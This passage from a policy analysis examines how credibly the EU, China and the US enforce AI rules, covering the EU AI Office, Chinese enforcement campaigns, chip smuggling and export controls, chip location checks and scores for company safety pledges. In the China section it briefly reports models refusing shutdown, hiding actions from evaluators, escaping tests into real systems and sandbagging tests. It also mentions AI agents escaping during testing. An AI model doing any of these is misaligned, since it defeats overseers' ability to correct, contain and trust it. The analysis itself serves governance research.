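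In October Virkkunen announced in Dublin that the AI Office had begun enforcing the rules and had sent requests on security, external evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins, after finding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. These subjects match those of the August requests, so this may have been the same round of questions.

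No order, recall or fine appears to have followed by early December. Four months is too short to conclude that the office is weak. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened a case against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later. A developer can release several generations of models in two years, so a fine that slow could arrive after the model is obsolete, too late to contain its risks.

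### Missing national regulators and postponed rules

National authorities enforce most of the AI Act's other rules, and many countries were slow to appoint them. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that 13 of the 27 member states had announced no authority a week before the deadline of 2 August 2025. It attributed the delays to disputes between agencies (as in France), slow parliaments (as in Luxembourg) and elections (as in Germany).

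In March 2026, the Commission's list of national contact points covered eight countries (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*). It still covered eight in April, and the national decisions for three of them, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain, were not final (European Commission, *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*). In August, 高's article was still giving Chinese readers the March figure. The count probably overstates the problem, because a country missing from the list may have chosen a regulator but not completed the paperwork.

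The EU has also postponed its rules for high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants. The rules for stand-alone systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. The same package of amendments also tightened the law by banning AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent.

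Neither delay directly weakens the EU's rules on frontier models, because the Commission alone enforces those, and it began on schedule. A foreign government should therefore keep two estimates of c for the EU, a fairly low one for high-risk systems and a higher one for frontier models. The delays matter to frontier safety mainly because they suggest how the EU responds when industry complains and regulators are not ready. Having postponed a deadline for hiring software, it might also postpone a stronger rule on dangerous models.

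### Can a small office use large powers?

Critics of the AI Office think that it can't use its powers effectively without more experts. If ten developers each released three important models a year, the 36 people in the evaluation unit would have 1.2 person-years for each model, assuming they did nothing else. That is enough to read a company's safety documents closely, but not much for repeating its tests or designing new ones. The problem is worse if the companies can hire away the best evaluators.

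The opposing view is that the AI Office does not have to test every model. Tax authorities audit few returns, and most people still pay, partly because they fear the penalty. The office can choose a few cases, require the company to provide evidence and impose a large fine if that evidence is false. It can also call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and on whistleblowers, who can report through a secure channel it has opened.

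How well penalties deter a company depends on what it gains by breaking the rules. A fine of 3 per cent of annual turnover equals about 11 days' revenue. If a company expects an early release to be worth an extra 1 per cent of its annual turnover, that fine will deter it only if it thinks the chance of paying is more than one in three. If the gain is above 3 per cent, even a certain fine will not deter it. A recall could cost much more. For a company that earns a fifth of its revenue in Europe, a six-month recall of all its models from the European market would cost about 10 per cent of annual turnover.

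The evidence so far favours the second view for matters that a company can document. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about serious incidents even before it could fine them, and in August the AI Office requested the right evidence with little effort from its staff. The evidence supports the critics on matters that require independent technical judgment. The office must know what a good safety test looks like to recognise when a company's test is bad, and it has not yet published an evaluation showing that it can.

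Neither view addresses the weakest part, which is information. The RubyGems incident became public only after about four months, when independent researchers revealed it. More engineers or bigger fines would help a little by deterring concealment. A clear duty to report escapes during testing, whether or not the model is on sale, would probably help more and cost much less.

The other serious limit is the act's reach. The act applies to American and Chinese developers that offer models in Europe, and their European sales give them a reason to obey. But a developer can avoid much of the act by using a new model only inside its American laboratories. In May 2026 members of the European Parliament called the EU's rules inadequate for Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities (Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*). Anthropic had offered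 the EU's cybersecurity agency access to the model, but at that time the EU could not have required it.

### How other governments read the record

No American or Chinese official appears to have said publicly whether the EU's small staff or postponed rules make its AI promises less believable. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) predicts that the new powers will strain relations between the Commission and American companies, but this journalist's forecast has little bearing on whether Washington thinks the EU can enforce its rules.

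Washington's reaction to the Digital Services Act is more informative. After the Commission fined X in December 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio denounced the penalty as an attack on American technology platforms. Later that month the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the law, from entering the United States. The dispute was about online content, so it is only indirect evidence about AI, but it suggests that American officials worry more about the EU punishing American companies than about it being too weak to do so. It also shows that the EU can face political retaliation when it enforces its rules against foreign companies, which might make it hesitate to recall an American model.

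The Chinese evidence is 高's article, which describes a move to "substantive enforcement". It treats the AI Office's powers as real but reports that national regulators lag behind. This reading is sensible, though it comes from a business journalist, not the Chinese government.

China might have its own reason to want a strong AI Office. Few frontier developers are European, so the EU's enforcement mostly restrains companies from other countries. If China thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the US government can hold American companies to a promise, and that the AI Office would stop three in ten of the breaches that the US government missed, it should put the chance that the promise is kept at 65 per cent. That is just short of the two-thirds needed for restraint in the earlier game, even if China is certain of the US government's good faith. Nobody has measured either number, and the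 AI Office would stop far fewer breaches inside American laboratories than among models on sale in Europe. But a capable EU regulator could make an American promise more believable to China, even without the US government's support.

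## Uneven enforcement: China

China's problem is almost the opposite of the EU's. Its government has broad powers over technology companies and enough officials to use them, but it uses them in bursts, mostly to control what AI services show the public. It also relies on local officials, who may prefer to protect a promising company. A foreign government therefore has to judge which rules Chinese officials care about and when they will enforce them.

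### The rules in force

China has no general AI law. On 3 November 2026 an official at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, promised to speed up work on a comprehensive one, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The justice minister made a similar promise in March, and TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* quoted the NDRC's spokesman making another in July. The cabinet first put a draft AI law in its annual legislative plan in 2023, so these promises are weak evidence that a law is close.

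Regulators have issued rules on one use of AI at a time, an approach that Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* calls "small-incision."

| Rule | In force since | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Provisions on recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Register influential algorithms |
| Provisions on deep synthesis | January 2023 | Label AI-made images, audio and video and prevent their misuse |
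| Interim measures on generative AI | August 2023 | Assess and register a service before offering it to the public |
| Measures on labelling | September 2025 | Mark AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's data |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | January 2026 | None; its AI clause only sets out policy |
| Measures on human-like AI | July 2026 | Protect users of AI companions, especially children |

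The measures on generative AI are the most important for developers. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued them with six other ministries. Lawfare describes registration as a condition of entering the market. A company must submit a self-assessment of more than 100 pages, covering the sources of its training data and the model's results on content tests. By the end of 2025 the regulator had registered 748 services, and another 435 applications built on registered models had completed a separate filing. Neither the EU nor the United States has a comparable check before release.

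But the measures do not apply to a model that a company never offers to the Chinese public. A developer could train a dangerous model and use it internally without registering anything. The EU's AI Act has much the same gap. The measures also set no fines of their own, though officials can impose penalties under older laws or suspend the service. A suspension is probably the bigger threat to a company with most of its customers in China.

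Many agencies in China share responsibility for overseeing AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* names the Cyberspace Administration, the NDRC, the army and several ministries, and finds that different bodies hold the authority over AI and the skill to test it, as in the United States.

China has moved faster on AI governance internationally than domestically. On 6 November, its lawmakers ratified the agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization (People's Daily's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026)), less than four months after 29 countries signed up as founding members. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models* describes the organisation as a way to help developing countries catch up in AI. That requires little restraint from Chinese companies, so the quick ratification is weak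 evidence of how China would treat a demanding treaty.

### Binding rules on content, guidance on catastrophe

The binding rules are mainly about content. The technical standard behind the self-assessment lists 31 risks, most of which concern banned political material, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing or violations of people's rights. No binding rule appears to require a developer to test whether its model could help build a biological weapon or escape human control.

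Official guidance covers these dangers much better. In September 2026 TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, published the industry-wide *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* under the direction of the Cyberspace Administration. It warns that AI shows signs of improving itself, and that people may be unable to predict or control the pace. It describes models that refused to shut down, hid what they had done from evaluators, or broke out of a test and into real computer systems. The last example sounds very like the attack on Hugging Face. The framework calls for work on shared rules for catastrophic risks, but companies face no penalty for ignoring the framework.

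Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, had already found growing concern about loss of control in the previous version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the regulator uses these yearly updates to keep its influence without rushing to issue new binding rules. However, the newsletter *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority, because it considered loss of control unlikely in the near term.

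That may be changing. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for China to quickly create a comprehensive system to control AI risks (China Daily, *Minister calls for AI risk control system*, 2026). If the promised law made parts of the framework binding, China would have a national rule on loss of control, which the United States lacks.

Foreign governments can see little of what Chinese developers do voluntarily. In July 2025 CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, released test results for 15 models from three companies. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT's tests have found high risks, but that most of the published results are anonymous. Chinese officials can presumably find out which developers' models are risky, but foreign governments cannot. Pledges have not made up for this lack of information, as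 AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found in October 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them.

### Enforcement by campaign

Chinese regulators often enforce their rules through campaigns. For much of the year, a local office may overlook routine violations because it is short of time or has other priorities. The central government then announces a campaign against a list of problems. Local offices look for offenders, report how many they found, and turn to other work. *Local detours on a narrow path* (2025), an analysis of how an AI treaty might fail in China, cites a report that describes AI enforcement there as campaign-style and "selective and uneven".

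The latest AI campaign began in April 2026. Its first stage covered unregistered models, weak content filters, poisoned training data and missing labels. The Cyberspace Administration said in July that officials had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps and other AI products by early that month. That is about twelve times the number of services and applications registered with the regulator at the end of 2025. Many of the products had broken rules other than the registration requirement, so the figure does not measure how many companies had failed to register. It does suggest that many violations had built up before officials looked for them.

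The second stage targeted content. According to the Cyberspace Administration's September statement, officials and platforms had removed 5.61 million items and acted against 49,000 accounts. Its examples include AI parodies of classic novels, fake disaster footage, face-swapping and disturbing cartoons for children. None involves a model that could help with a weapon or escape its developer's control. The closest either statement comes to a frontier risk is the first one's report that MiniMax, a Shanghai developer, had blocked people from using its AI to write viruses and phishing software.

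Companies can guess which services will attract the regulator's attention. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) advises that the regulator is more likely to take down an unregistered service if it has many users or generates illegal content, and notes that the founder of one chatbot service, Alien Chat, faces criminal prosecution over pornography. Focusing on such services is a sensible use of limited staff, but it would make a dangerous model with few users and no illegal content a low priority.

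In the game between countries A and B, c is the chance that a willing government can hold its companies to a rule. It rises during campaigns and falls after them. Suppose c is 0.9 during campaigns and 0.5 at other times, and campaigns take up half the year. The average is 0.7, but a company that can choose when to break the rule will wait for the campaign to end. B should therefore use a figure close to 0.5 for breaches that can be timed, such as a secret training run. The claim that campaigns make China's AI promises less believable is an inference from the game, and no foreign official appears to have made it publicly.

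### Four ways a treaty could fail

*A Narrow Path*, a proposal by the campaign group ControlAI, includes a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful AI models. Independent national regulators would license models above a certain size and could shut down training runs, prosecute staff or dissolve a company. *Local detours on a narrow path* examines how this plan would work in China's political system and predicts problems with regulators, local governments, laboratories and eventually the national leadership.

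The plan depends on regulators that politicians cannot overrule, but China's leadership can overrule any regulator. The analysis cites a failed attempt to regulate the power industry independently in the early 2000s, and the sudden halt to the stock market listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, in 2020. In its hypothetical scenario, a regulator makes small concessions under pressure, such as accepting an incomplete report on a training run, until a laboratory is close to superintelligence. The analysis proposes requiring competence, transparency and outside oversight instead of independence, following the example of China's civil nuclear industry, where Party-led agencies work with inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency.

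The diagnosis is right, but Ant is an odd example because political pressure made enforcement stricter in that case. A regulator's lack of independence weakens a treaty only if the leadership wants leniency. The nuclear precedent is also limited, because China, as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, decides which civilian facilities to open to the agency's inspectors. Its record shows that Party-led bodies can work with foreign inspectors, but not that China would admit inspectors to sites it wants to keep secret.

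Local governments may obstruct a national policy even when Beijing sincerely supports it. Their leaders win promotion through growth, investment and prestige, so they have reason to help a successful local laboratory by delaying an inspection or softening a safety assessment. Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins (2024), in *Comparative Global AI Regulation*, similarly describe Chinese AI governance as centralised in appearance but driven in practice by regional competition and local economic development. *Local detours* relies mainly on evidence from pollution control. In Hebei and Shandong, officials protected their industries by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors, until central inspection teams bypassed them.

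It proposes that a treaty body offer local officials equipment and training, which would also let outsiders watch what they do, and that Beijing take more direct control. The offer is clever, though Chinese officials would surely see that it is also a way to monitor them. Direct control is more promising for AI than for pollution, because China has huge numbers of factories but only a handful of frontier developers, most of them in Beijing, Shanghai, Hangzhou or Shenzhen. A central ministry could supervise each developer itself. Data centres are harder to supervise this way, since poorer provinces such as Guizhou compete for them. The analysis offers no case of a local government shielding an AI developer from a safety rule, so it infers this danger only by analogy with pollution.

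Laboratories might also deceive a regulator that was trying hard to control them. The analysis describes a scenario in which a laboratory trains several models, each below the legal limit on compute and some on grey-market chips, passes an audit of its paperwork, and then merges the models into one that is far more capable. As evidence that Chinese companies lack internal checks, the analysis cites the retailer Pinduoduo, whose app exploited security flaws in phones to collect users' data. It suggests recording snapshots of models during training, building security into chips, and using the Party committees that already exist inside many technology companies.

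Little of this is unique to China. California and the EU also rely on compute thresholds, and OpenAI filed no formal report with the EU about its agents' activity on RubyGems. The merging scenario is a little far-fetched, because combining separately trained models has usually brought modest gains. Passing off one long training run as several short ones would be a simpler way to cheat. Party committees are the most distinctive remedy and could give the government a source inside every developer. But they would report what the Party wanted to know, so a foreign government would benefit only if China's leadership already cared about the treaty.

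Finally, the leadership might change its mind, which the analysis describes as the biggest obstacle. According to the analysis, China is more likely to comply while it needs foreign chips and markets than once it can make its own chips. The analysis recommends sanctions for leaving a treaty and rewards for staying, including access to advanced chips, senior roles in joint projects and a share of the profits from very capable AI. It applies the same reasoning to the United States, which is already self-sufficient.

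Chips may be a weaker inducement than this suggests. TC260's framework lists foreign export controls as a safety risk because they could cut off China's supply, and a government that thinks this way will try to become self-sufficient whatever it is offered. China was not yet self-sufficient when its foreign ministry dismissed Dario Amodei's proposal for a coordinated slowdown as "fearmongering" (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). President Trump also opposed a slowdown, so doubts about political will apply to both countries.

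Regulators, local officials and laboratories affect c, and better monitoring and training may raise it. A change in national interest lowers w, the chance that the government means to comply. Neither China nor the United States has yet accepted a limit that would test its commitment.

### Can Beijing act faster than Washington?

The opposing view is that central control makes China a more reliable enforcer once its leaders decide to act. *Local detours* partly supports this view, suggesting that strong national mandates and Party involvement could embed safety commitments inside laboratories. There is good evidence that Chinese regulators can act quickly. They summoned Ant's executives on 2 November 2020, and the Shanghai exchange halted the company's listing, worth about $37 billion, the next day. In December 2020 China opened an antitrust case against Alibaba, an online shopping company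 that owned about a third of Ant, and fined it 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) less than four months later. The European Commission, by comparison, took two years to fine X €120 million.

China can also write rules quickly. Its measures on generative AI took effect in 2023, about four months after the public draft. California's frontier safety law took almost two years.

This evidence measures how long officials took to act after the leadership had decided. Alibaba had been pressing merchants not to sell on rival platforms since 2015, about five years before those four months of enforcement began. The government also eased its pressure on technology companies when economic growth slowed in 2022. Ant and Alibaba were also easy to catch because a stock market listing is public and merchants complain, whereas a secret training run has no such witnesses.

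The Chinese government does not appear to have stopped a frontier model because of a catastrophic risk, so it is unknown how quickly it would do so. If China's leaders became convinced that a model threatened their own control, they would probably act faster than the US government. The US government might also act quickly in a crisis, but American companies could challenge an order in court. If the danger fell mainly on other countries, or the model promised a decisive lead, China's leaders could use the same central control to protect the developer.

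### A banned gas over eastern China

Two atmospheric studies of CFC-11, an ozone-destroying gas once used to make foam insulation, show what can happen when Chinese companies break an international rule. The Montreal Protocol required all countries to stop producing the gas by 2010, except for a few exempt uses, and governments were reporting almost no production.

Stephen Montzka and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, analysed air samples from a worldwide network of stations. The amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere had been falling steadily, but after 2012 the decline slowed by about half. Using a model of how the gas spreads and breaks down, they calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes (give or take 5,000), or 25 per cent. Old foam still leaks CFC-11, but they could not explain such a large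 rise without new production. Samples from Hawaii suggested that the increase came from eastern Asia.

*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby et al., 2019) used frequent measurements from two islands, one South Korean and one Japanese, and combined peaks in the readings with wind models to locate the source of the gas. Eastern China emitted about 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. The increase came mainly from in and around Shandong and Hebei, the provinces that *Local detours* cites for under-reporting smog. It accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise in emissions, and no station was well placed to trace the rest.

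In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese companies had confirmed using CFC-11 to make foam. The Chinese government inspected manufacturers and promised tougher enforcement. Later measurements showed that global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes, or a quarter, between 2018 and 2019, and that emissions from eastern China returned to roughly their earlier level. The timing suggests that enforcement worked, but researchers cannot determine from air samples why factories stopped using CFC-11.

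The breach looks more like involuntary defection than cheating by the central government, which gained almost nothing from it. Small manufacturers wanted a cheaper chemical, and Beijing was able to stop most of the violations once foreigners had published the evidence. The case supports the idea that Beijing can enforce a rule well when it is embarrassed into trying, but outsiders took more than five years to establish that there was a problem.

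Much less of the method carries over to AI. Japan and South Korea could measure Chinese emissions from their own territory, without China's permission or help, because the wind carried the gas there. AI training emits no such gas. A data centre uses electricity and gives off heat, but neither shows which model its chips are training or how dangerous it is. The delay would also matter more. The ozone layer could recover from a few extra years of emissions, but a government cannot recall a model once copies have spread.

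### Pollution readings before and after automation

The other measured case is local officials' reporting of air quality to Beijing. China's central government judged cities partly on air quality, but for years relied on data that the cities' own staff collected and reported. During its "war on pollution", it installed automatic monitors that sent readings directly to the central authorities.

*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Michael Greenstone, Guojun He and colleagues, 2022) used this change to measure how misleading the old figures had been. The title refers to the difficulty a principal (here the central government) has in getting an agent (a local official) to do what it wants. Cities automated their monitors on different dates. For each of 654 stations, the researchers compared reported levels of PM10, a measure of small particles in the air, just before and just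 after the switch. There was no reason for actual pollution to jump on that day, so a sudden change in the figures would come from the reporting.

Reported PM10 rose by 35 per cent immediately and stayed higher. If the automatic readings were accurate, the earlier ones had captured only about 74 per cent of the true level. Online searches for face masks and air filters also increased, which suggests that residents had not known how bad the air was. The evidence is convincing on the size of the gap but less so on its cause, because some of the old error may have come from careless measurement or missing data rather than deliberate falsification.

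Chinese AI regulation still resembles the old system in that the developer writes the self-assessment on which registration depends. The study suggests that Beijing, and any foreign government relying on Beijing, should be wary of data that a company or its local backers control. Direct readings from data centres might be harder to falsify, though not impossible. In 2016, officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton gauze into the intakes of automatic air monitors to improve their scores.

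Dangerous capabilities are also harder to measure than dust. PM10 has an agreed unit, and running a monitor does not change how much of it is in the air. TC260's framework notes that some models have deliberately done worse on tests when they recognised they were being tested. An automatic record of a developer's compute use could be accurate and still give the regulator little information about what the model can do.

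Reported pollution in Chinese cities rose after monitoring improved, even though the air had not changed. If China set up a strong system for reporting AI incidents, the number of reported incidents would probably also rise at first. A foreign government that took this as a sign of worsening compliance would lower its confidence just as the evidence was getting better.

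## Rules that are hard to enforce: chip export controls and company pledges

Even a willing government with a large, skilled regulator would struggle to enforce some rules. Companies may be able to hide a breach easily or carry it out across borders, or the rule may be too vague to show what counts as a breach. American export controls on AI chips have been hard to enforce because the chips are easy to move and hide. Companies' voluntary safety pledges are hard to enforce mainly because their wording is vague.

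Since 2022 the United States has required a licence to export its most powerful AI chips, and has refused licences for China by default, according to C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026). The controls are a long-running test of whether a government can keep track of AI chips, which an agreement to limit AI development would probably require. They are not themselves an AI safety commitment, because China never agreed to them.

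### How many chips reached China

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that smugglers had brought chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. The group is 90 per cent confident that the true number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that many developers used to train the frontier models of 2023 and 2024. If the estimate is right, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI compute and 3 per cent of the world's.

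Its researchers estimated the total in two ways. They added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists said had gone missing or left legal supply chains, which came to nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents. They then adjusted this for false allegations, chips that never arrived, and undetected smuggling. They guessed that about a quarter of smuggled compute had been detected, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allowed for anything from 10 to 80 per cent. This method gave a median estimate of about 530,000.

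For the other estimate, they multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each sold in a year. Journalists had found dozens of sellers, some with a few dozen chips and others with thousands. This gave a median of about 700,000 chips. The two results are fairly close. They should match, because every smuggled chip has to leave a legal supply chain and reach a buyer.

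That is less reassuring than it looks because two alleged schemes make up almost nine-tenths of the reported total. One involves servers from the American manufacturer Super Micro, and the other involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Epoch AI counted them separately, but an indictment from December 2026 links them, so some servers may have been counted twice.

Other estimates are similar but not independent. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk, a newsletter, used that figure to estimate 452,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI used part of the CNAS method. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, instead examined Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data, and concluded that restricted chips were probably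 reaching Chinese universities and research institutions. This evidence supports the claim that smuggling is widespread, but not any particular total.

### A small bureau with large cases

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the chip export controls. BIS's funded positions rose from 403 in fiscal year 2013 to 585 in 2024, according to GAO, Congress's audit office, but its staff also enforce controls on Russia and many other technologies. BIS has 25 export control officers abroad. The Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America’s Technological Edge* found that only one covered all of South-East Asia and Australia.

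The bureau's 2026 budget was $235 million, less than a tenth of the value of the servers in the Super Micro case. According to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027 Impacting Export Controls Enforcement*, the bureau asked Congress for $450 million for 2027, including money for 290 more enforcement agents and 40 more officers abroad. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026), the head of the bureau, told Congress that penalties before the Trump administration had been "anemic".

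American prosecutors made three fairly small cases public in 2025, involving about 1,800, 1,600 and 126 H100 equivalents by Epoch AI's count. The largest figure comes from a plea deal, which makes it firmer than most numbers in the count.

The Super Micro case is far larger. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a company co-founder and a sales manager over servers worth $2.5 billion, which Epoch AI converts to about 141,000 H100 equivalents. On 8 December they added a third defendant, accused of buying servers for Megaspeed and other customers in China, some with ties to the Chinese military. According to the Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), the co-founder is awaiting trial and the other two men are fugitives. No court has ruled on these allegations.

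Enforcement against Megaspeed was slow. Commerce investigators began examining the company in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, but says the government never sent it a formal warning. A senior Democrat said Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had since admitted under oath that some of the company's chips had reached China.

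A shortage of staff may not be the only reason the chip controls are hard to enforce. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) quotes a source saying that smuggling cases had "died inside Commerce", and reports that the department's investigators turned to the FBI. Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book", according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). If the insiders are right, the amount of smuggling partly reflects a lack of will, and a determined government could enforce the same rule better. Commerce did tighten the controls in November, which Dille's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026) describes as the first policy response to the scandal.

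### Transit states

Most of the chips in the large cases passed through other countries, where American officials have little authority. A transit country may have too few customs officers to check what is inside a server, or may not see enforcing an American rule as its job. It also earns money from data centres and trade, and bears little of the risk that worries American officials.

Singapore has an efficient government, so weak customs control is only part of the explanation. In February 2025, its prosecutors charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled suppliers about the destination of servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips. The men were not charged with breaking American export law. Malaysia went further that July by requiring a permit for exports and transshipments of American AI chips. Both steps help, but an exporter can switch to a neighbouring country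 with looser rules.

Transit states also make it harder to establish whether a breach has happened. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to reporting cited by Epoch AI, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so might have gone to China or been in storage. Huang said in a prepared statement that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. Outsiders could not determine whether it had, even with Nvidia's help and an inventory.

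Some Chinese companies do not need to import chips, because they can rent computing power in foreign data centres over the internet. Epoch AI leaves such rentals out of its estimate because American rules generally allow them. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, complained in December about Chinese developers using chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

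### Chips that report their location

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of showing whether they have been moved illegally. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. In November negotiators were considering adding it to the annual defence bill, but it had not become law by 8 December.

The toughest option in the bill is a location check by "ping". A trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Because no signal can travel faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. A chip that replies that quickly to a server in Singapore cannot be in mainland China, which is nearly 2,000 kilometres away at its closest. This assumes that the reply comes from the chip itself and not from a device impersonating it. A missing reply is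 harder to interpret, since the owner may have moved the chip, switched it off or scrapped it.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do it, though they put nothing in writing.

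The bill may be weaker than its purpose suggests. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) points out that the Commerce Department could choose "periodic" inspections instead of pings. Rehman adds that inspections work only if the owner cannot prepare for them. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound. The committee's version also gives Commerce up to a year after enactment to impose the first requirement, and chips without the feature would continue to leave the country in the meantime.

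### What the record means for an AI agreement

An AI agreement would have to cover undeclared chips. Baker and colleagues argue that governments would need to show both that known data centres are doing what their owners report and that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips. They focus on rules for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled compute is more than a hundred times the size of such a project.

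A small fraction of the smuggled chips would be enough for a serious breach. An H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so a developer with 33,000 of them, 5 per cent of the central estimate, could reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations in about three months. A chip inventory that was 95 per cent complete would therefore not by itself rule out a secret frontier model, although the developer would also need electricity, engineers and fast connections between the chips, which might reveal the project.

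The record may also understate how well an agreement could be enforced. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so the Chinese government has no reason to stop it. If China signed an agreement, its police and customs officers would also look for undeclared chips. That would help a lot against smugglers and disobedient companies, but not if the Chinese government itself were hiding the chips. An agreement might start with an amnesty that let each side declare all its chips, including smuggled ones. The agreement would also have to cover Chinese-made chips, which do not appear in American export records.

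American politicians treat the record as a matter of trust, mostly in American companies and their own government. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Scott asked whether "supposedly American companies" could be trusted with sensitive technology without constant oversight. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, asked why the government had let Nvidia put national security at risk. Neither was discussing an AI safety agreement, but a senator who thinks China evades chip limits would probably want strict verification in a treaty.

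Chinese officials have treated the controls and the tracking proposals as threats. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible security risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. China might therefore reject a location check that American companies designed and ran, but accept one that both governments could inspect.

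China could also conclude that the American government cannot control its own companies, which would lower c in the game between countries A and B. But China has reason to doubt that the United States is willing to restrict chip sales, too. BIS now allows limited sales of the H200, which has about the same raw computing power as the H100. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips*, a forum post, cites a CNAS estimate that the rule would permit sales of about 900,000 H200s. That is more than Epoch AI's central estimate of everything smuggled through 2025, so a change in American policy could matter more than years of weak enforcement.

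### Scoring company pledges

Company pledges are hard to enforce for a different reason. A regulator can know a great deal about a company and still be unable to tell whether it has kept its pledges. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments that the White House had obtained from them, most in 2023. It divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company had outsiders try to break its model's safeguards, and gave a point only if documents the company had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the item.

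The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came top with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, while Apple, which signed later than the others, came last with 13. Companies scored lowest on the commitment to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. They averaged 17 per cent on it, and 11 scored zero. They did even worse on one item that matters greatly to an international promise, sharing non-public safety information with the government. Only two of the 16, OpenAI and Anthropic, showed that they did this.

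A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and describing security measures in detail could help thieves. A company with a high score might have done the same things without the pledge. Wang and colleagues found that the earliest signatories averaged 69 per cent and the next group 45 per cent, but they suspect that the early group's business practices already fitted the commitments better.

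SaferAI, a French nonprofit, did a similar exercise for the Seoul pledges in December 2025. It used 65 criteria, based on risk management in industries where accidents can kill, to score the twelve safety frameworks that companies had published. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. Companies generally did not quantify the risk they would accept or specify the capability level at which they would pause development. The frameworks were therefore weakest on the most important Seoul promise, to stop when a risk is intolerable.

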